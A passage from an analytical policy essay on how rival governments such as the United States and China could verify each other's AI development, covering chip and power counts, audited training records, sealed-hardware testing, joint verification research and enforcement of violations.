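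No examination of a system can prove that its owner won't use it. Inspectors could check that a launch needs approval from several officials, but not whether those officials will give it. The promises of restraint that Patell and Guest discuss therefore need support from outside the system. Such promises may be easier to support because they have to hold only until the rival expects to catch up.

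### Counting chips and power

The simplest way to estimate an upper limit on what a government could have built is to count its chips. Inspectors would start with sales records from the few factories that make advanced chips and match them to known data centres. They would then visit the sites to count the chips, and return to check that none had moved.

Measuring electricity use is a cruder check that needs less access. A site that draws 150 megawatts and uses 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, has about 100,000 chips. If inspectors know only that each chip accounts for between 1.2 and 2 kilowatts, the site could have anywhere from 75,000 to 125,000 chips. That gap of 50,000 is five times the lower of Barnett's figures for training a leading model.

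Timing a chip's replies could also help prove where it is. A trusted station sends the chip a coded message and measures how long the reply takes. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within two milliseconds means the chip is within 300 kilometres of the station. The method fails if someone extracts the chip's secret key and uses it to reply from another machine. Barnett wants governments to require such a mechanism in the next generation of chips, with no way to turn it off.

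A complete count of a government's chips puts an upper limit on the computing it could have used for training, but that limit becomes less informative as algorithms improve. Barnett cites estimates suggesting that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At those rates, the same chips could in two years do work that once needed 9 to 3,600 times as much computing.

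Inspectors would learn the sites' locations, their hardware and perhaps how guards and software protect them. Large data centres are hard to hide from satellites, so listing them may give away little. Military sites are a bigger problem, because a government may refuse to open them whether or not they contain AI chips. Baruch's 1946 demand for a survey of Soviet resources met a similar difficulty. Smugglers could also supply unrecorded chips, and developers are learning to train one model across many small sites.

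Outsiders can already do some of this verification. Barnett notes that most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres, which researchers track from public information. But no two rivals have inspected each other's AI data centres under an agreement.

A chip count can make a preventive attack less attractive. In the earlier example, B attacked when it thought a secret programme was more than about 28% likely. Suppose B initially thinks one is 40% likely, and inspectors then find nothing. If the inspectors would find a secret programme 60% of the time, B's estimate falls to 21% and it doesn't attack. If they would find one only 30% of the time, the estimate falls only to 32% and B attacks anyway. Unlike a test of this year's model, a ceiling on chips also limits what A can build next year. It could therefore ease B's fear of A's growing power, as long as A can't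 quickly buy more chips.

### Checking the record of a training run

Inspectors could also check what the chips have been doing. One method has four steps:

1. During training, the developer saves copies of the model at regular intervals and logs the data and settings used in between.
2. It gives the inspectors a cryptographic fingerprint of each copy and log, so that it can't alter them later without detection.
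3. Afterwards, the inspectors pick some intervals at random.
4. They repeat the training for those intervals on hardware they trust and compare the results with the saved copies.

If the developer has falsified 5% of the intervals, checking 60 of them gives about a 95% chance of catching the falsification. In a run of 10,000 intervals, these checks take 0.6% of the original computing. The developer can't tell in advance which intervals will be checked.

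A successful check shows that a particular model came from the recorded run, with roughly the recorded data and amount of computing. It could also show that the developer stopped for safety tests when it said it would. But it can't rule out another run that the developer never recorded. To rule that out, inspectors would have to combine the records with a chip count. If the records account for only 90% of the work that 100,000 chips could have done, the other 10% equals 10,000 chips running the whole time, which might be enough to train a leading model.

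The same calculation can also give slightly different results on different chips, so inspectors have to allow a margin of error, which a skilled forger could try to exploit. The method's greatest weakness, however, is that inspectors would have to use the model's data and settings, which for a leading model are among the developer's most valuable secrets.

The inspectors could repeat the calculation inside a sealed machine that outputs only whether the results match. They could also use a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical method of proving a statement about secret data without revealing the data. Researchers have experimented with using such proofs to verify how a model was trained, but only on models far smaller than the leading ones.

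A simpler kind of monitoring would distinguish training from ordinary use of a finished model. Inspectors could then enforce a ban on new training while companies kept selling their existing models. Barnett reports early work on this but finds that it must move beyond prototypes and demonstrations and be able to withstand attacks by a state. If neither side trusts the monitoring, the remaining option is to switch the chips off and let the rival's inspectors confirm it, which would also end the chips' commercial use.

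Verified records of past caution would be most useful for slowing a race between governments that fear accidents. The RAND game of Abraham and colleagues requires confidence in a rival's restraint, which these records could provide. If a sealed machine checked the records, neither side would have to reveal how capable its model was. The records would be less useful for preventing an attack, because the system's owner could still speed up next month.

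### Testing inside sealed hardware

A government that wants a rival to believe how capable its AI system is could let the rival test it on a machine that both sides trust. They would first agree on the test and the software to run it. The owner would load the model and the rival would load its test questions, both encrypted. The machine would confirm with a digital signature that it was running the agreed software, carry out the test, release the score and erase everything else.

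The score would prove that the model could do at least that well on those questions. Only someone who controlled the machine could learn how the model worked or what the questions were. Scores still reveal something about the model's abilities. Ten yes-or-no results can distinguish 1,024 profiles, so an owner would want to limit the number of tests.

In the air-defence example, A kept its system secret if disclosure would let B repair enough of its defences to cut A's chance of winning a war below 0.7. B could load a copy of its air-defence software into a sealed machine, A could load its AI, and the machine could report only whether the attack worked. B would then know that A was strong but not which flaw to repair. Even if B then searched for flaws generally and cut A's chance of winning to 0.75, A would do better by disclosing than by fighting.

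Such a test would therefore help most with bargaining. It would do little to ease a government's fear of its rival's growing power, and a high score could provoke an attack if it convinced a rival that had doubted the capability that it had little time left to act. A score could also speed up a race by showing that the two sides were nearly equal.

The test also depends on who makes the machine. Neither Washington nor Beijing would readily put its best model into hardware that the other had built. Attackers can sometimes recover secrets from a chip by measuring its power use or other side effects of its work, and Barnett mentions this as a way to steal a model from secure hardware. The owner could also load a weaker model than its best one, so the test could show that the owner has a capability but not that it lacks one.

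The Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory, dealt with a similar problem of trust. According to Bucknall and colleagues, the observed country could inspect the aircraft before take-off or supply its own, and the treaty fixed the resolution of the cameras. Rival governments could likewise inspect several copies of a testing machine together and choose one at random to use. A modern chip is much harder to inspect than a camera, though, because it contains billions of tiny parts.

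Bucknall and colleagues report early proofs of concept for test environments that keep the questions private. Allies already test models together without such protection. In December 2024, for example, the British and American AI safety institutes published a joint test of OpenAI's o1 model. Neither shows that a rival could test a secret model without learning its secrets.

| Route | Already in use | Early experiments or prototypes | Still a proposal |
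|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and power | Estimates from public information about large data centres | Hardware that monitors how chips are used | Inspections between rivals, and location checks that can't be turned off |
| Training records | Developers' own logs and saved copies | Zero-knowledge proofs of training | Checks on every large training run |
| Sealed tests | Joint testing by allied institutes, without sealed machines | Environments that keep test questions private | A rival's test of a secret military model |

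### What rivals could build together

Rivals would trust a method of verification more if they had helped to develop it. The United States and the Soviet Union worked together on nuclear verification in the Joint Verification Experiment, which helped them make progress on arms control. Bucknall and colleagues examine whether rivals could do similar work on AI, and what each side might give away:

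| Area of joint work | Example | What it might expose or allow |
|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | Confirming how much computing a training run used | Weaknesses in hardware or security, or a hidden flaw that lets one side cheat |
| Protocols | A common definition of an AI incident | Little, unless the rules go into detail about security |
| Infrastructure | Shared computers for safety research | Details of national systems, or computing power that one side misuses |
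| Evaluations | Tests of a model's hacking ability | Ways to get better performance from a model, and knowledge of cyber defences |

They judge verification methods and protocols the easier areas. A method that confirms a claim the owner has already made needn't reveal anything new about the system, and protocols mostly record what both sides already know. Neither research on measuring computing nor a common rule for reporting incidents is likely to make anyone's models stronger.

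The judgement about protocols looks sound, and the incident channel of September 2026 needs that kind of definition. Verification is a less certain case. Engineers may need detailed knowledge of a chip to design a check for it, and a participant could plant a flaw that later lets its government cheat. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the methods in public and paying rewards to people who find flaws. This would protect both sides, but also show potential cheats how the checks work.

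Evaluations are the most awkward area, because a tester needs the best available techniques to measure how strong a model is. If a government shares those techniques, its rival can use them to improve its own models, but if it withholds them, the rival may underestimate what both sides' models can do. Rivals could begin with tests for false or biased answers, which are less sensitive but reveal less about military strength.

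American and Chinese researchers collaborate more often than those of any other two countries, and in 2017 China became the largest foreign partner of American researchers in AI safety. This gives the two governments a pool of experts who already know one another, though it doesn't make either willing to share secrets.

### Exchanging information before inspections are possible

Barnett proposes that the United States and China begin without waiting for perfect inspection, by telling each other where their major AI data centres are and how capable their internal models have become. The exchange would build the trust that later inspections need and help each side judge whether the other was close to a catastrophically dangerous system.

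His larger aim is to preserve governments' ability to restrain AI development if they ever decide they must. He thinks smuggled chips, better algorithms and the release of dangerous models could each take away that ability, and that nobody would recognise the point of no return in time. That is a reason to start early, though a weaker one for a government that never expects to want such restraint.

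A list of data centres would be much more useful to a rival than an update on internal capabilities, because the rival can check the list against satellite images and electricity use. A false entry or an omission would damage the sender's reputation, and a list that matched what the rival already knew would give it some reason to believe the rest of the entries. The update is much harder to check, and the sender has a strong incentive to misrepresent its capabilities.

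For the same reason, a list of locations would do more to calm a rival than an unverified capability report. The list would slightly increase the danger of attack if it included sites the rival hadn't found. Such a report might start a useful conversation, but a rival that was already afraid would probably believe the alarming parts and doubt the reassuring ones.

Governments could reduce the risk of cheating by exchanging information in small steps. If each exchange gave away something worth 2 and the whole series was worth 50, neither side would gain much by cheating early. Cheating would become more tempting near the end, when there were few exchanges left to lose.

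### Whether anyone would act on a violation

Detecting a violation achieves little if nobody responds to it. In its case against arms control in general, the National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, argues that the United States usually avoids confronting opponents who break agreements, because it wants to protect the negotiating process, and keeps obeying the rules long after they have stopped. The institute also doubts that hostile states will ever limit weapons they consider critical to their aims.

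AI would make it even harder to confront violators. A banned missile in a photograph is hard to explain away, but a government could blame a software fault for the 10,000 chips' worth of missing work in the earlier example. The other government's officials could accept that excuse without seeming foolish if they wanted to save the agreement. In Coe and Vaynman's model, punishment follows once cheating is detected. But if B responded to only half the violations it detected, an 80% chance of detection would deter A no better than a 40% chance with certain punishment, and A would cheat.

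The doubt about hostile states is less convincing as a general rule. Barnett points out that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites under the START treaties despite deep distrust. According to an analysis in the online magazine War on the Rocks, arms control is possible in tense periods as well as calm ones, and people often misunderstand the effects of violations.

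Governments also have to want an agreement before they can use any of these methods. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* makes this point about arms control talks, which often focus on how to share proof without helping spies. Uncertainty caused by a new leader or social unrest can make agreements possible, according to New Books Network's summary of *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), Vaynman's book on arms control between adversaries. These opportunities may be short, and a government can use one only if its engineers have already built and tested the means of inspection.
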